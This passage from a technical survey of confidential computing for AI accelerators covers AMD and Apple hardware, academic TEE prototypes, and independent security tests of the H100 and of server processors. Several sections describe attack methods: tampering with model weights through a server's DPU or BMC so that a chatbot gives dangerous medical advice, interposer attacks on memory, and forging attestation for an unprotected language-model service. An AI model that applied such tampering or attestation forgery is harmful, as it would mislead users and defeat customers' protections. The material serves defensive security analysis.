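- a TEE with Trusted I/O, AMD's name for TEE-I/O
- a cryptographic unit in each GPU's links to other GPUs, which can encrypt traffic with AES-256-GCM
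- an arrangement in which a virtual machine does not have to trust the host's operating system, and its protected area extends over all the GPUs it uses

The MI455X is the GPU in AMD's Helios rack, which connects 72 GPUs so they can share memory. AMD says operators can divide the rack's network among several tenants. If the protection works as described, a customer could spread a model over many GPUs without any data crossing the links between them in plaintext.

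Link encryption is optional, so a provider could presumably leave it off. A customer would want the attestation report to include that setting, but AMD does not say whether it does.

The white paper also leaves unclear how the MI455X secures its connection to the host processor. That connection uses Infinity Fabric, which lets the processor read and cache GPU memory directly, and a TEE has to restrict this kind of access. AMD describes encryption for the links between GPUs but not for the link to the host. It also does not explain how Trusted I/O, which it developed around a PCIe standard, works over Infinity Fabric.

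Memory encryption is similarly uncertain. AMD's *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure* advertises "encrypted memory and interconnects" for Helios but does not specify which memory. The phrase may refer only to the EPYC processors, which already encrypt their memory. The white paper describes the GPU's 432 gigabytes of on-package memory at length without mentioning encryption.

AMD's (2026) launch statement for the whole MI400 series is vaguer, mentioning secure boot, encrypted links between GPUs and "hardware-based protections". The MI430X, a GPU in the series that AMD aims at government and scientific computing, probably shares the TEE, but AMD specifically claims it only for the MI455X.

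AMD does not name a driver, a firmware version or a release of ROCm, its GPU software, that turns the TEE on. Customers may already be able to turn on the MI455X's TEE, or it may still be waiting for software. By early December 2026 the MI455X had been on the market for less than five months, and NVIDIA's customers waited longer than that for the H100's TEE software. Buyers should ask AMD which software version enables the TEE before they rely on it.

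Like NVIDIA, AMD described a full TEE only when it introduced a new architecture, and it has not announced firmware that would add one to the MI300X or the MI355X.

### Apple's server chips

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024, more than a year before Google's service. Both run models too large for a phone on private data. Apple's servers use its own chips, which put the processor, GPU and neural accelerator on one piece of silicon with shared memory, so data does not have to cross a PCIe bus between them.

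Apple relied largely on security hardware that its phones already had. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor on the chip, protects the keys, and secure boot ensures that the server starts only software that Apple has signed. Apple added an operating system stripped down for this one job, without a remote shell or general-purpose logging. This new software let the existing security hardware protect AI workloads in a data centre. Like Google's TPU platform, Apple's system locks down the whole server.

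Apple lets outsiders check more than Google does. It publishes its server software for researchers to examine and records every release in a public log. A user's phone encrypts its request only to servers whose attested software appears in that log, whereas Google's design checks the TPU servers internally. Apple could still cheat, since it designs the chips and issues their certificates, but it would have to compromise its own hardware or record the malicious software in the public log, where researchers could find it.

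The service does not help the company in the medical-records example, because Apple does not rent these servers to customers who want to run their own models.

### Amazon, Intel, Microsoft and Huawei

Amazon's Trainium, Intel's Gaudi, Microsoft's Maia and Huawei's Ascend remain unclassified for lack of evidence, so any of them may have a TEE.

Security features elsewhere in a server do not show whether its accelerator has hardware support for trusted execution. Amazon's cloud, for example, runs on the Nitro System, a set of dedicated cards and a minimal hypervisor that Amazon designed so that its staff cannot log in to the machines that host customers. This limits what an Amazon administrator can do on a server with Trainium chips, but it does not show whether a Trainium chip has its own key or whether a customer can get a signed report from it.

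Intel's Gaudi accelerator may be unable to decrypt data even when the server has a TDX processor, and Microsoft's TDISP demonstration did not involve its Maia accelerator. Huawei pairs many of its Ascend chips with its own Arm-based processors, so the lists of supported Intel and AMD processors do not apply to those servers.

The table summarises the status of each maker's chips. "Not described" means the maker's documents listed in the last column do not settle the point.

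| Maker | Generation | Device key | Memory isolation | Link encryption | Outside attestation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPUs from Trillium on | Yes, tied to a Titan chip | Claimed, mechanism not described | Between servers; not described between TPUs | Planned | Google; Anderson and colleagues |
| Google | TPUs before Trillium | Not described | Not described | Not described | Not described | Google |
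| AMD | MI350 series | Yes, through DICE | Between tenants; not described against the host | Between GPUs | Of the GPU's identity, not of a TEE | AMD |
| AMD | MI455X | Yes, root of trust on the chip | Yes | Between GPUs, optional | Supported through SPDM; no software release named | AMD |
| Apple | Server chips in Private Cloud Compute | Yes, in the Secure Enclave | Whole server locked down | From the phone to the server | Yes, by the user's phone | Apple's 2024 announcement |
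| Amazon, Intel, Microsoft, Huawei | Trainium, Gaudi, Maia, Ascend | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | None |

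## What research prototypes show about adding protection later

Most cloud providers still rely on accelerators without a TEE, mainly because of cost, according to *ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025). Since 2018, academic groups have tried to protect such chips without waiting for the makers, by changing the GPU's own controller, the server around it, the software, or the connection between host and accelerator. Designs that change less of the existing hardware are easier to install, but they usually rely on more assumptions about the hardware they leave unchanged.

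### Changing the GPU's command processor

A GPU's command processor fetches the commands the driver has queued and passes them to the engines. The driver also writes the GPU's page tables, which determine the physical memory each program can access. A hostile driver can therefore add a victim's page to another program's tables and read the contents.

Volos, Vaswani and Bruno (2018), in *Graviton*, propose to take this power away from the driver. Their design works like this:

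1. At each start, the GPU generates a fresh attestation key and signs it with a permanent key that the manufacturer burned into fuses.
2. The customer's software, running in a processor TEE, requests a secure context on the GPU. The command processor returns a signed report and an encryption key that only this software can unwrap.
3. The driver still chooses where data goes in GPU memory, but it has to ask the command processor to update the page tables. The command processor records who owns each 4-kilobyte page and refuses any request that would give one customer's page to another.
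4. To free a page, the driver needs an authorisation code that only the holder of the encryption key can compute. The command processor wipes the page before anyone else can use it.

The ownership record sits in a part of GPU memory that neither the host nor the GPU's other engines can access. On a GPU with 6 gigabytes of memory, the record takes up 12 megabytes, or about 0.2%.

The assumed attacker controls the operating system, the hypervisor and the driver, and can tap the PCIe bus. Volos and colleagues trust only the processor and GPU packages, including the memory stacked inside the GPU's package. Their threat model excludes side-channel and denial-of-service attacks.

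No GPU had the new features, so the researchers emulated them on NVIDIA Titan GPUs, using an open-source driver and interrupts that the host handled. Machine-learning benchmarks ran 17% to 33% slower, mostly because of encryption and decryption. These results are a fair guide to the slowdown, but they do not test the security, because the host in the prototype did work that the design is meant to keep away from it.

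Volos and colleagues write that Graviton could be added to existing GPUs with little added complexity. They mean existing designs, since Graviton leaves the processing cores and memory controller unchanged. The chip still needs the fused key, an engine that generates key pairs, and address checks in its PCIe controller, none of which can be added to a finished GPU. NVIDIA's Ampere Protected Memory, which used only firmware, kept data secret but not code. Volos and Vaswani later worked on the Graphcore prototype, where the designers could change the hardware.

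### Changing the path to the GPU

*Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) presents HIX, which redesigns the Intel server around an unmodified GPU. HIX extends Intel's SGX, whose protected areas are called enclaves. It moves the core of the GPU driver out of the operating system into its own enclave and makes that enclave the only software that can access the GPU.

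This requires three hardware changes. New processor instructions let the enclave claim a GPU and register the addresses of its control registers. The processor's memory management unit then checks every new address translation and rejects any that would give other software access to those addresses. The PCIe root complex, the hub that links the processor to the cards, freezes its routing settings so that a hostile operating system cannot redirect the traffic.

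Before first use, the driver's enclave checks the GPU's BIOS and resets the GPU to clear any planted code. The customer's program encrypts its data inside a second enclave, and a small program on the GPU's cores decrypts it after the transfer. If the operating system kills the driver's enclave, the GPU stays locked until somebody shuts the server down and restarts it, which clears the GPU's memory.

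HIX protects against hostile software, but Jang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the PCIe bus and GPU memory, a limitation they attribute to using an unmodified GPU. An attacker with special equipment could inject packets into the bus, and the GPU could not reject them.

The researchers emulated the processor and PCIe changes in virtual-machine software connected to a real GeForce GTX 580. Nine benchmark programs ran about 26% slower on average, but the slowdown varied widely. In a separate test, the largest matrix multiplication took only 6% longer because it spent most of its time on arithmetic. A path-finding program that moved 256 megabytes to the GPU but did little computation took about two and a half times as long.

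HIX could protect an existing GPU, but only in a server with a processor that Intel never built. It requires new hardware from the processor's maker instead of the accelerator's maker, so it doesn't help owners of existing servers.

### Changing only the software

SAGE and Honeycomb bear most directly on whether software can enable a TEE, because operators could install them without new hardware.

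SAGE attests GPU code from a processor enclave. According to Wang and colleagues' survey of accelerator TEEs, the enclave holds the keys and sends the GPU a small program that verifies the customer's task as it runs. Other programs on the GPU's cores encrypt and decrypt the data and launch the customer's code. SAGE's developers used an A100, so the method works on a chip without a full TEE.

The check detects a replaced or altered task. However, Wang and colleagues point out that it works only at run time and cannot establish a chain of trust from the moment the chip starts. If the GPU's firmware is compromised, the checking program runs on top of that firmware. The A100 makes such a compromise harder by refusing firmware without NVIDIA's signature. But SAGE doesn't give a remote customer a signed statement from the chip about which firmware version it loaded, so an old version with a known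 flaw might go unnoticed.

Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) designed Honeycomb because hardware changes take a long time to reach production. Before loading a GPU program, Honeycomb uses static analysis, which examines code without running it, to check what memory the program can use. If every program on the GPU has passed this check, the GPU has less need for circuits that confine programs while they run. The prototype used an AMD Radeon RX 6900 XT GPU and a processor with SEV-SNP.

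Checking programs does not stop the host from tampering with the GPU through its registers. Honeycomb relies on privileged code on the CPU to prevent that, which Wang and colleagues see as a risk. They count about 22,000 lines that Honeycomb adds to a normally small security layer, where a bug would do the most damage. Splitting up the driver software probably still reduces the total amount of trusted code, because a customer who runs AMD's ordinary GPU driver inside a confidential virtual machine has to trust all 5 million lines of it. However, Honeycomb depends on a privilege level that only AMD's processors have.

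Wang and colleagues list no encryption or attestation module on the GPU side of Honeycomb. The customer's evidence therefore comes from the CPU, and the customer has to assume that the attached GPU is genuine.

Neither hardware nor software designs have dealt well with side channels. In *Telekine*, Hunt, Jia and colleagues (2020) argued that earlier GPU TEE proposals failed to address them, and demonstrated an attack to show how serious the problem was. Graviton and HIX exclude side channels from their threat models, as does ccAI, which came five years after Telekine.

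### Adding a controller between host and accelerator

ccAI comes from a Chinese university group and Ant Group, a financial technology company. It puts a security controller on the PCIe connection in front of the accelerator and adds a small kernel module, the Adaptor, to the customer's confidential virtual machine. Every accelerator on PCIe receives its data and commands in packets with a standard header, so the controller can inspect them without special knowledge of the chip.

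A job goes through these stages:

1. The customer checks attestation reports from the virtual machine and the controller. The controller has its own root of trust, with a permanent key that its manufacturer installs. The virtual machine and the controller then agree on encryption keys.
2. The accelerator's usual driver sets up a transfer. The Adaptor finds the sensitive data in it, encrypts the data and puts it in a bounce buffer.
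3. The controller compares each packet's type, sender, destination and address with a table of rules.
4. It drops packets from unauthorised senders. It decrypts weights and inputs and checks them for tampering, while it checks commands and generic model code only for tampering. Interrupts and similar traffic pass through unchanged.
5. The controller passes plaintext to the accelerator and encrypts the results on the way back. When the job ends, it resets the accelerator to clear its memory.

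Wang, Tang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the host's software, taps the PCIe bus and may try to tamper with the accelerator or the controller. They trust the confidential virtual machine and assume that the accelerator's firmware contains no malicious code.

The weak point is the short link between controller and accelerator, which carries plaintext because chips such as the A100 cannot decrypt PCIe traffic. The designers propose to seal the controller, the link and the accelerator in a chassis with pressure and temperature sensors, and to include the sensor readings in the attestation report. This should expose somebody who opens the chassis, but it is weaker than decryption inside the chip because an attacker who defeated the sensors could read the weights with ordinary bus-tapping equipment.

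Attesting the accelerator also remains difficult. If the accelerator has its own root of trust, the controller can work with it. Otherwise, the designers suggest either software attestation such as SAGE, which has the limits described above, or a new connection that the accelerator's maker would have to provide.

The prototype ran on an Intel FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Wang, Tang and colleagues tested it with three NVIDIA GPUs, including the A100, and with accelerators from Tenstorrent and Enflame, without modifying the makers' drivers or the applications. On the A100, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 took between 0.05% and 5.67% longer to respond. The delay stayed below 1% for single requests and rose to about 5% when the GPU processed 24 or more at once. These figures depend heavily on engineering, as an early version that exchanged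 messages with the controller for every small transfer took about nine times as long.

This prototype is the best evidence that somebody other than the accelerator's maker can add substantial protection to finished chips. It requires added hardware, though, and each controller serves one accelerator and one virtual machine. Traffic sent directly between GPUs over NVLink does not pass through the controller, so the design does not cover a model spread over several linked GPUs. The designers have not adapted it to NVIDIA's SXM modules, which do not plug into ordinary PCIe slots, and say they would need an openly documented data format to do so. An operator would also have to find a company to manufacture the controller. Customers would have to trust that company as they now trust NVIDIA or AMD, because it installs the permanent key.

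### A processor enclave bridged to an accelerator

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a simpler arrangement in which a service could keep users' data and model weights confidential, with or without support in the accelerator.

With native support, as on the H100, the accelerator handles its own decryption and attestation. Without native support, the operator can "bridge" the accelerator to a processor enclave, so that it becomes an extension of that enclave. There are two ways to do this:

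- The processor or the hypervisor allows only the enclave to access the accelerator. For example, only the processor cores that belong to the enclave may run code that uses it. The accelerator can also have a range of memory that the host may write to but not read.
- The operator treats an entire virtual machine as the TEE and attaches the accelerator to it. This needs no special handling, but an attacker then has a whole operating system and its services to attack.

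Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the bridged approach is "not airtight", because data travels unencrypted from the processor to the accelerator. They add that a secure version still needs isolation inside the accelerator, memory encryption, and a way to turn off the accelerator's debugging and monitoring features. An accelerator without native support may lack most of these, so the bridge removes less of the hardware requirement than it first appears to.

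Suppose the provider in the medical-records example offers a bridged A100. The records have to pass through shared memory, where the hypervisor can read them unless something encrypts them first. The bridge is therefore useful mainly to a customer who trusts the provider's hypervisor and wants protection from other tenants or individual employees. The customer would get an attestation report from the processor but none from the A100.

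The difference matters most for valuable models. A report by the research organisation RAND, cited by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, defines five levels of security for model weights. For the top two, meant to withstand state-sponsored attackers, the TEE must protect against physical attacks. A bridge that sends weights over PCIe in plaintext would not provide that protection.

### What the software-only designs replace

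The table compares the designs that add no hardware with the minimum hardware requirements for a TEE on an accelerator. The entries for SAGE and Honeycomb are based mainly on how the survey classifies their parts.

| Requirement | SAGE | Honeycomb | Bridged enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device key and root of trust | Replaces them only while a job runs; assumes honest firmware | Assumes a genuine GPU | Assumes a genuine accelerator |
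| Control of accelerator memory | Replaces part of it with a launcher program on the GPU | Replaces it with checks on programs before loading | Assumes it |
| Shutting out the host | Replaces part of it with the same launcher | Replaces it with privileged code on the processor | Replaces it with limits set by the processor or hypervisor |
| Link encryption | Replaces the circuits with programs on the GPU's cores | Adds no encryption module to the GPU | Leaves it out |

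Encryption is the easiest of these to replace with software, and Graviton and HIX also ran it on the GPU's cores for data transfers. Software on the processor can also do much to shut out the host, if the customer trusts that software. None of the three designs can give an existing chip a permanent secret that its owner has never been able to read.

### How the wider field compares

The survey by Wang and colleagues helps check whether these prototypes are typical. It sorts 51 designs by where the controlling logic sits. For accelerators on separate cards, the usual kind in data centres, 26 of 34 designs put it in the accelerator or in hardware next to it, five rely mainly on the processor's side, and three combine the two. For accelerators that share a chip with the processor, as in phones, 11 of 17 designs rely on the processor's side. There the processor already controls the memory that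 the accelerator uses, so software can provide much more of the protection.

Wang and colleagues list four designs, including Honeycomb and ACAI, that pair a particular processor TEE with older accelerators such as the A100. All four change privileged software on the processor's side. The ccAI researchers disagree about ACAI and say that it works only with accelerators that support TDISP, the standard behind TEE-I/O. A fifth design, HETEE, covers servers whose processors also lack a TEE. It adds a controller to the PCIe connections of a whole rack and requires applications to use a special programming interface.

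Attestation is the largest gap. Of the 44 accelerator models the surveyed designs used, 34 had no attestation at all, including 18 of the 19 NVIDIA models. Only Huawei, Graphcore and NVIDIA had built complete attestation into any of their models. SAGE is the only design the survey describes as attesting an accelerator through software. Many other prototypes assume that the accelerator has a root of trust, including some that ran on chips without one. The survey credits HIX, for example, with a root of trust on the accelerator, although its test GPU was an ordinary gaming card.

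The other common omission is protection against physical attacks. By the survey's count, 30 of the 51 designs leave data open to at least one such attack because they do not encrypt a memory or link that an attacker could reach.

These counts describe research, not the accelerators in use. The 44 models include gaming cards and phone chips, and the researchers only simulated some of them, such as early TPUs. Chenxu Wang is the first author of both the survey and the ccAI paper, so the survey is not an independent check on ccAI. Only 12 of the 51 teams released their source code, which makes it hard for others to repeat the tests or move a design to another accelerator.

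## What independent security tests found

Independent researchers have tested the H100's protections, the attestation available to cloud customers, the management hardware around the GPU, and the processors that run confidential virtual machines. The H100 held up fairly well, but the processors' memory encryption did not. This matters for GPUs because NVIDIA's design depends on the processor's TEE.

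### Tracing a closed system

At the MLSys conference in 2026, Gu and colleagues from IBM Research and Ohio State University presented the most thorough outside inspection of the H100. Their server had eight H100s and AMD EPYC processors with SEV-SNP, and they attached one of the GPUs to a confidential virtual machine. They ran driver 550.54.15, NVIDIA's first general release for confidential computing, and the later 570.86.15.

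NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel driver and of the driver for unified virtual memory, which gives the processor and the GPU a common set of addresses. It does not publish the source of the CUDA software or the GPU's firmware. The researchers used different methods for each part:

- They added code to the open drivers that logged every request to the GPU's engines.
- CUDA encrypts data with OpenSSL, a widely used library, so they loaded a modified copy of OpenSSL that recorded each call.
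- They compared the results with NVIDIA's patents, which are more detailed than its white papers but use broad legal language.

This shows what the software in the virtual machine sends to the GPU, but not what the GPU does with it. For example, NVIDIA's engineers said in a talk that the Foundation Security Processor sets up confidential mode and handles attestation, while the patents describe the SEC2 microcontroller doing both. Gu and colleagues found more evidence for SEC2 but could not tell for certain which is right. They note that the answer doesn't affect security, because both components are inside the trusted part of the chip.

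### What the host can still read

NVIDIA's BAR0 decoupler is a circuit meant to hide most of the GPU's registers from the host. To test it, the researchers wrote a program that acts as a hostile administrator would, reading the entire 16-megabyte BAR0 window four bytes at a time, for about 4.2 million reads. They ran it with confidential mode off and on.

| Result of a read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
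|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | About 11.8% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

About 333,000 fields returned values with the mode off, so turning it on cut the number by more than 99%. This is good evidence that the decoupler works broadly as NVIDIA's engineers describe.

The 1,042 remaining fields are harder to judge because NVIDIA does not document what most of them do. Gu and colleagues ask the company to explain each one. They identified one exposed value themselves, a pointer that moves whenever the GPU logs a memory error.

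The scan only read registers, so it could not find any that the host can write to but not read. A readable register that held zero at the time would also look the same as a hidden one, so the true number of readable registers may be somewhat higher than 1,042.

### Six routes between processor and GPU

Gu and colleagues found six routes by which data moves between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU. Five of them carry mostly management traffic, and the researchers could follow these through the open drivers. Contents that included secrets were encrypted, but some of the surrounding information was not.

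| Route | What it carries | What the host could see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to the GPU System Processor (GSP) | Management commands and replies | Queue headers in plaintext, with possible reordering, repetition or omission of requests |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Small blocks that the driver reads or writes | Whether a transfer is large or small, from its timing |
| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory accesses | When the GPU logs a new fault |
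| Unified virtual memory | Commands that move and map memory | The queue and completion signals of the channel that sets up the others |
| Memory scrubbing | Commands that wipe freed memory | The wipe commands, and completion signals that the host could alter |
| CUDA | Weights, inputs, GPU programs and their launch settings | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The requests to the GSP leaked the most. To interpret the traffic, the researchers took the encodings of 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's developer kit. They then read the shared queue from the hypervisor, as a dishonest provider could. They could not read the commands themselves, but the plaintext headers showed when the driver sent a request and sometimes revealed its type. A provider could also change the markers that show which request comes next. Gu and colleagues say this might repeat, reorder or drop requests, but they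 do not report carrying out such an attack.

To examine the timing leak, the researchers recorded all 4,394 transfers through the GSP during one virtual machine's lifetime. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. The provider in the medical-records example could therefore distinguish large transfers from small ones, but this would reveal almost nothing about a patient.

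SEC2 sends its completion signals in plaintext because, on the H100, it can decrypt data but not encrypt it. A provider could therefore forge the signal that SEC2 has finished wiping some memory. The harm is probably small, because each GPU serves one confidential virtual machine at a time and erases its memory at every reset. Gu and colleagues could not explain the limitation and want NVIDIA to clarify it. On the older Ampere chips, SEC2 encrypted everything it wrote out of the protected region, so the limitation on the H100 may be a design choice rather than a missing circuit.

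CUDA carries the company's weights and records, but outsiders know less about it than about any other route. The researchers saw the CUDA software fetch encryption keys for the copy engines and for SEC2, which fits NVIDIA's description. They could not follow the data further, and they describe their account of how CUDA protects it as speculation.

### What this confirms of NVIDIA's account

Gu and colleagues confirm several parts of the engineers' description. Confidential mode closes the host's usual route into protected GPU memory. The driver and the GPU agree on a master secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different engines, directions and privilege levels. Each channel keeps its own initialisation vector counter. None of the tests recovered a customer's data or weights.

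NVIDIA's protections are less uniform than its account suggests. The company added encryption to its existing software one component at a time, and some components still expose information that a newly designed system would probably hide. The researchers recommend also encrypting the headers and signals, and either making transfer times constant or adding random delays.

The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team, but their paper does not record a reply or a fix. NVIDIA may have since changed some of what they found. Their GPU's board firmware was older than the version NVIDIA requires for Protected PCIe, its mode for eight-GPU servers. They also did not inspect multi-GPU modes or TEE-I/O, which their platform did not support.

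### Attestation across processor and GPU on Google Cloud

A customer who rents a confidential GPU needs evidence about both the GPU and the CPU, which come from different manufacturers. In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the Greek security company CENSUS tested whether a customer could combine the evidence. The company used machines from a private preview on Google Cloud, each with an H100 and fourth-generation Intel Xeon processors. The processors supported TDX, so they were evidently among the special parts that Intel made for cloud providers.

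Attestation worked separately for the processor and for the GPU. Intel's Trust Authority, an online service that checks attestation reports, can also appraise both in one step, but compatibility problems prevented this on Google Cloud. CENSUS therefore linked them by hand:

1. The customer's program sends a random number to a server program inside the confidential virtual machine.
2. The server program creates a new certificate. It then obtains a report from the processor that contains the random number and the certificate's fingerprint.
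3. The customer checks Intel's signature, the random number and the measurements of the virtual machine. The certificate now identifies a program inside that machine.
4. The customer connects using the certificate. The server program confirms that the GPU is ready and in full confidential mode, and then has NVIDIA's service attest it.
5. The customer checks the resulting token against its own policy and uploads the workload.

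The link between the two chips is therefore software. The customer has no direct proof that the GPU in the token is attached to the virtual machine in the processor's report. The customer relies on the server program to query the right GPU, and on the processor's report to show that nobody has altered that program. If the processor's report is false, the GPU's report proves very little.

CENSUS also found that the GPU's report covers the firmware that the driver loads, but not the driver itself. A malicious driver could load genuine firmware, pass the GPU's check and still interfere with the key exchange. To prevent this, the customer has to include the driver in the virtual machine's measurements, for example with the file-integrity checks built into Linux.

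The study tested how much of the processor's evidence an outsider can verify. The testers predicted some of the measurements for a standard Ubuntu image, and several matched exactly. They also rebuilt the Intel program that signs TDX reports and got the same fingerprint as Intel's own copy. They could not do this for the TDX module, because Intel provided no way to reproduce it. Google let customers check that its start-up firmware was the official version but did not publish the source code. This is consistent with ANSSI's complaint about cloud providers that year.

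An NVIDIA driver newer than the one in the deployment guide crashed the virtual machine's kernel. The testers also could not use Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), a feature that divides one H100 among several customers, and did not find out why. The likely reason is missing software support, since NVIDIA's list of supported modes that August included only whole GPUs.

CENSUS concludes that attestation and isolation generally worked as intended. It tested one early-access service with one combination of software, and Google may have fixed some of the problems since then. The software link between the chips matters more than those problems because it comes from how the two attestation systems fit together.

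### Tampering through the server's management hardware

The security company Eclypsium worked with NVIDIA to show how someone could alter a model by compromising the server it runs on. Eclypsium published the work as *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* on 29 October 2026.

A CNN report, carried in Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, describes two demonstrations. In one, researchers changed a model's weights so that it gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, the tampered system told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The medical company in the running example would fear this kind of attack as much as theft, because doctors might unknowingly act on a false summary.

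The attacker does not need physical access to the server but generally needs network access to either its data processing unit (DPU), a processor that handles networking and other data-centre work, or its baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer for managing the server remotely. Certain security settings must also have been disabled. An attacker who controls the DPU can then read and change the server's memory, and Eclypsium says the attack takes less than a minute.

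An NVIDIA spokesperson told CNN that the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory-access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium replied that whether those protections work depends on how operators configure them. NVIDIA has itself warned that BMCs often run outside normal security monitoring and use firmware from other companies.

The CNN account does not mention confidential mode, so the work is probably evidence of what can happen to a server without a TEE, not of a flaw in that mode. On a server with a confidential virtual machine and an H100 in confidential mode, the DPU should read only ciphertext from the virtual machine's memory, and the GPU's firewall should block the DPU's access to the weights. No published test has confirmed this for Eclypsium's attack.

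The findings matter more for NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal, which has no confidential virtual machine. There, the customer's own operating system probably has to keep such devices out of memory.

### Cheap attacks on server memory

A server's memory modules are separate components plugged into the motherboard, so someone with physical access to the machine can reach the wiring between the modules and the processor. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that get around a processor TEE's memory encryption by placing an interposer between the processor and the memory.

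| Attack | Server memory | TEEs affected | What the researchers gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Reading and altering protected memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | A key for signing attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel attestation keys, and private keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |

CybersecAsia dates the disclosure of Battering RAM and WireTap to 30 September 2025. TEE.fail, disclosed on 28 October, matters most of the three for GPUs because it affects TDX and the newer servers that use DDR5. The two earlier attacks still matter for some GPU servers because NVIDIA supports the H100 with AMD's third-generation EPYC processors, which use DDR4.

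All three exploit the processors' deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same memory address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer cannot read the data directly but can recognise repeated values, and the pattern can reveal a secret key while the processor is using it. NVIDIA's encrypted transfers to the GPU do not have this weakness, because the sender changes the initialisation vector for every message.

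Researchers had previously estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report building it for under $1,000 from second-hand parts. The attacker also needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. A dishonest provider already has both, but a visiting technician would still need to compromise the operating system.

Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reports that one version of the device fits into a 17-inch briefcase, that the attack takes three minutes, and that nobody has to reconnect the device afterward. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post on an Ethereum research forum, gives the attack time as about 15 minutes, but either attack would fit into a maintenance visit.

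The researchers used fully updated machines. On Intel's processors, they extracted the key that certifies a machine's attestation keys. With it, they could sign reports that passed as genuine even though the software was running without any protection. On AMD's newest processors, they recovered private keys from inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop someone from reading the data off the memory wiring.

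### Why this also defeats GPU attestation

TEE.fail tested dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX virtual machines, some of them with confidential NVIDIA GPUs. The researchers forged the processor's report and presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. This let them run a chat application for a language model without any TEE while it passed NVIDIA's attestation. They did not break into a GPU or extract a key from one.

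The borrowed report worked because, as Goodin explains, NVIDIA's reports do not identify the virtual machine using the GPU. CENSUS had to fill the same gap with its own server program. Customers can normally rely on that program because the processor has measured it, but someone with Intel's signing key can replace the program and still produce a satisfactory report.

If a dishonest provider did this to the medical company, the company would receive a valid-looking processor report and a genuine report from an H100 in another building. It would then send the key to its weights to software that the provider controls.

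NVIDIA could change its reports to identify the virtual machine, which would make borrowing much harder. But the provider could then use its own H100 in confidential mode with a forged processor report. The company's software decrypts the weights on the processor before the driver encrypts them again for the GPU, so the provider could copy them while they are decrypted. TEE-I/O would not solve this, because the weights would still pass through the virtual machine's memory on their way to the GPU.

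The Graphcore prototype would be less exposed because its customers encrypt the whole job on their own premises, so a broken processor TEE on the rented server would reveal only ciphertext.

### How the vendors replied

The researchers notified Intel, AMD and NVIDIA between April and August 2025, according to CyberInsider. None of the three promised a fix for chips already sold.

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan any mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel also considers physical attacks out of scope. Its spokesman told Goodin that fuller memory protection would make servers significantly more expensive to own, and that Intel was still looking for a better balance. Intel has also said that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption on existing processors.

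NVIDIA said that physical security, together with protections such as TDX, reduces the risk to GPUs. TDX is one of the technologies the researchers had defeated, which weakens this answer. The answer is also hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's white paper on Hopper and Blackwell, in which Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against interposers on DDR memory among the company's goals. NVIDIA relies on the processor for that protection, but processor makers do not promise it.

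The vendors' technical documents exclude these attacks, but Goodin counted more than a dozen organisations that gave confusing, misleading or false assurances about what TEEs protect against. A customer who chose confidential computing because of such assurances may be relying on it in a situation that the processor makers exclude.

The risk depends heavily on where the server is. The large cloud companies guard their data centres, and an attacker would have to enter one, open a particular server and leave without being caught. According to the forum post, this is reasonable protection for most customers. The risk is much greater where the operator is unknown, such as in blockchain networks that anybody with a suitable server can join. The researchers demonstrated several of their attacks on this kind of service.

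Goodin points out that a government could also order a cloud company to carry out such an attack. Physical security would not protect the server in that case, because the company guarding it would be the attacker.

### What changed in 2026

An attestation report does not include a machine's location, so a customer cannot tell a server in a guarded data centre from one in an attacker's basement. Most of the follow-up work addresses this problem. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check a server's location or cloud provider, while others accept only processors they know to be in secure places.

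Intel has published a standard way for operators to vouch for their servers, called Platform Ownership Endorsement. The operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor, and the customer checks it along with the usual report. If the operator resets the processor to its factory state, the processor gets a new identity and the old endorsement no longer applies. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* calls this the most important upcoming development, but notes that Intel had not yet released the tools for it.

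According to the post, Microsoft's Azure already includes a certificate showing that a confidential virtual machine runs in Azure. Google had no equivalent for its TDX and SEV-SNP machines, although work on one was reportedly under way. An outsider with the right hardware could therefore run Google's published firmware and produce a report that looked as if it came from Google.

These measures can work on existing servers without new chips and would make it much harder for a stranger to impersonate a cloud provider. The medical company could use them to reject a forged report from an unknown machine. However, they rely on the provider to tell the truth about its own data centre, while a TEE is supposed to protect the customer even if the provider is dishonest.

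### Which weaknesses an update can fix

The table sorts the weaknesses by what it would take to remove them. The entries on Gu and colleagues' findings are partly inferred, because NVIDIA has not said what it can change.

| Weakness | Found or described by | Could an update fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext headers in GPU request queues | Gu and colleagues | Probably, with a new driver and signed GPU firmware |
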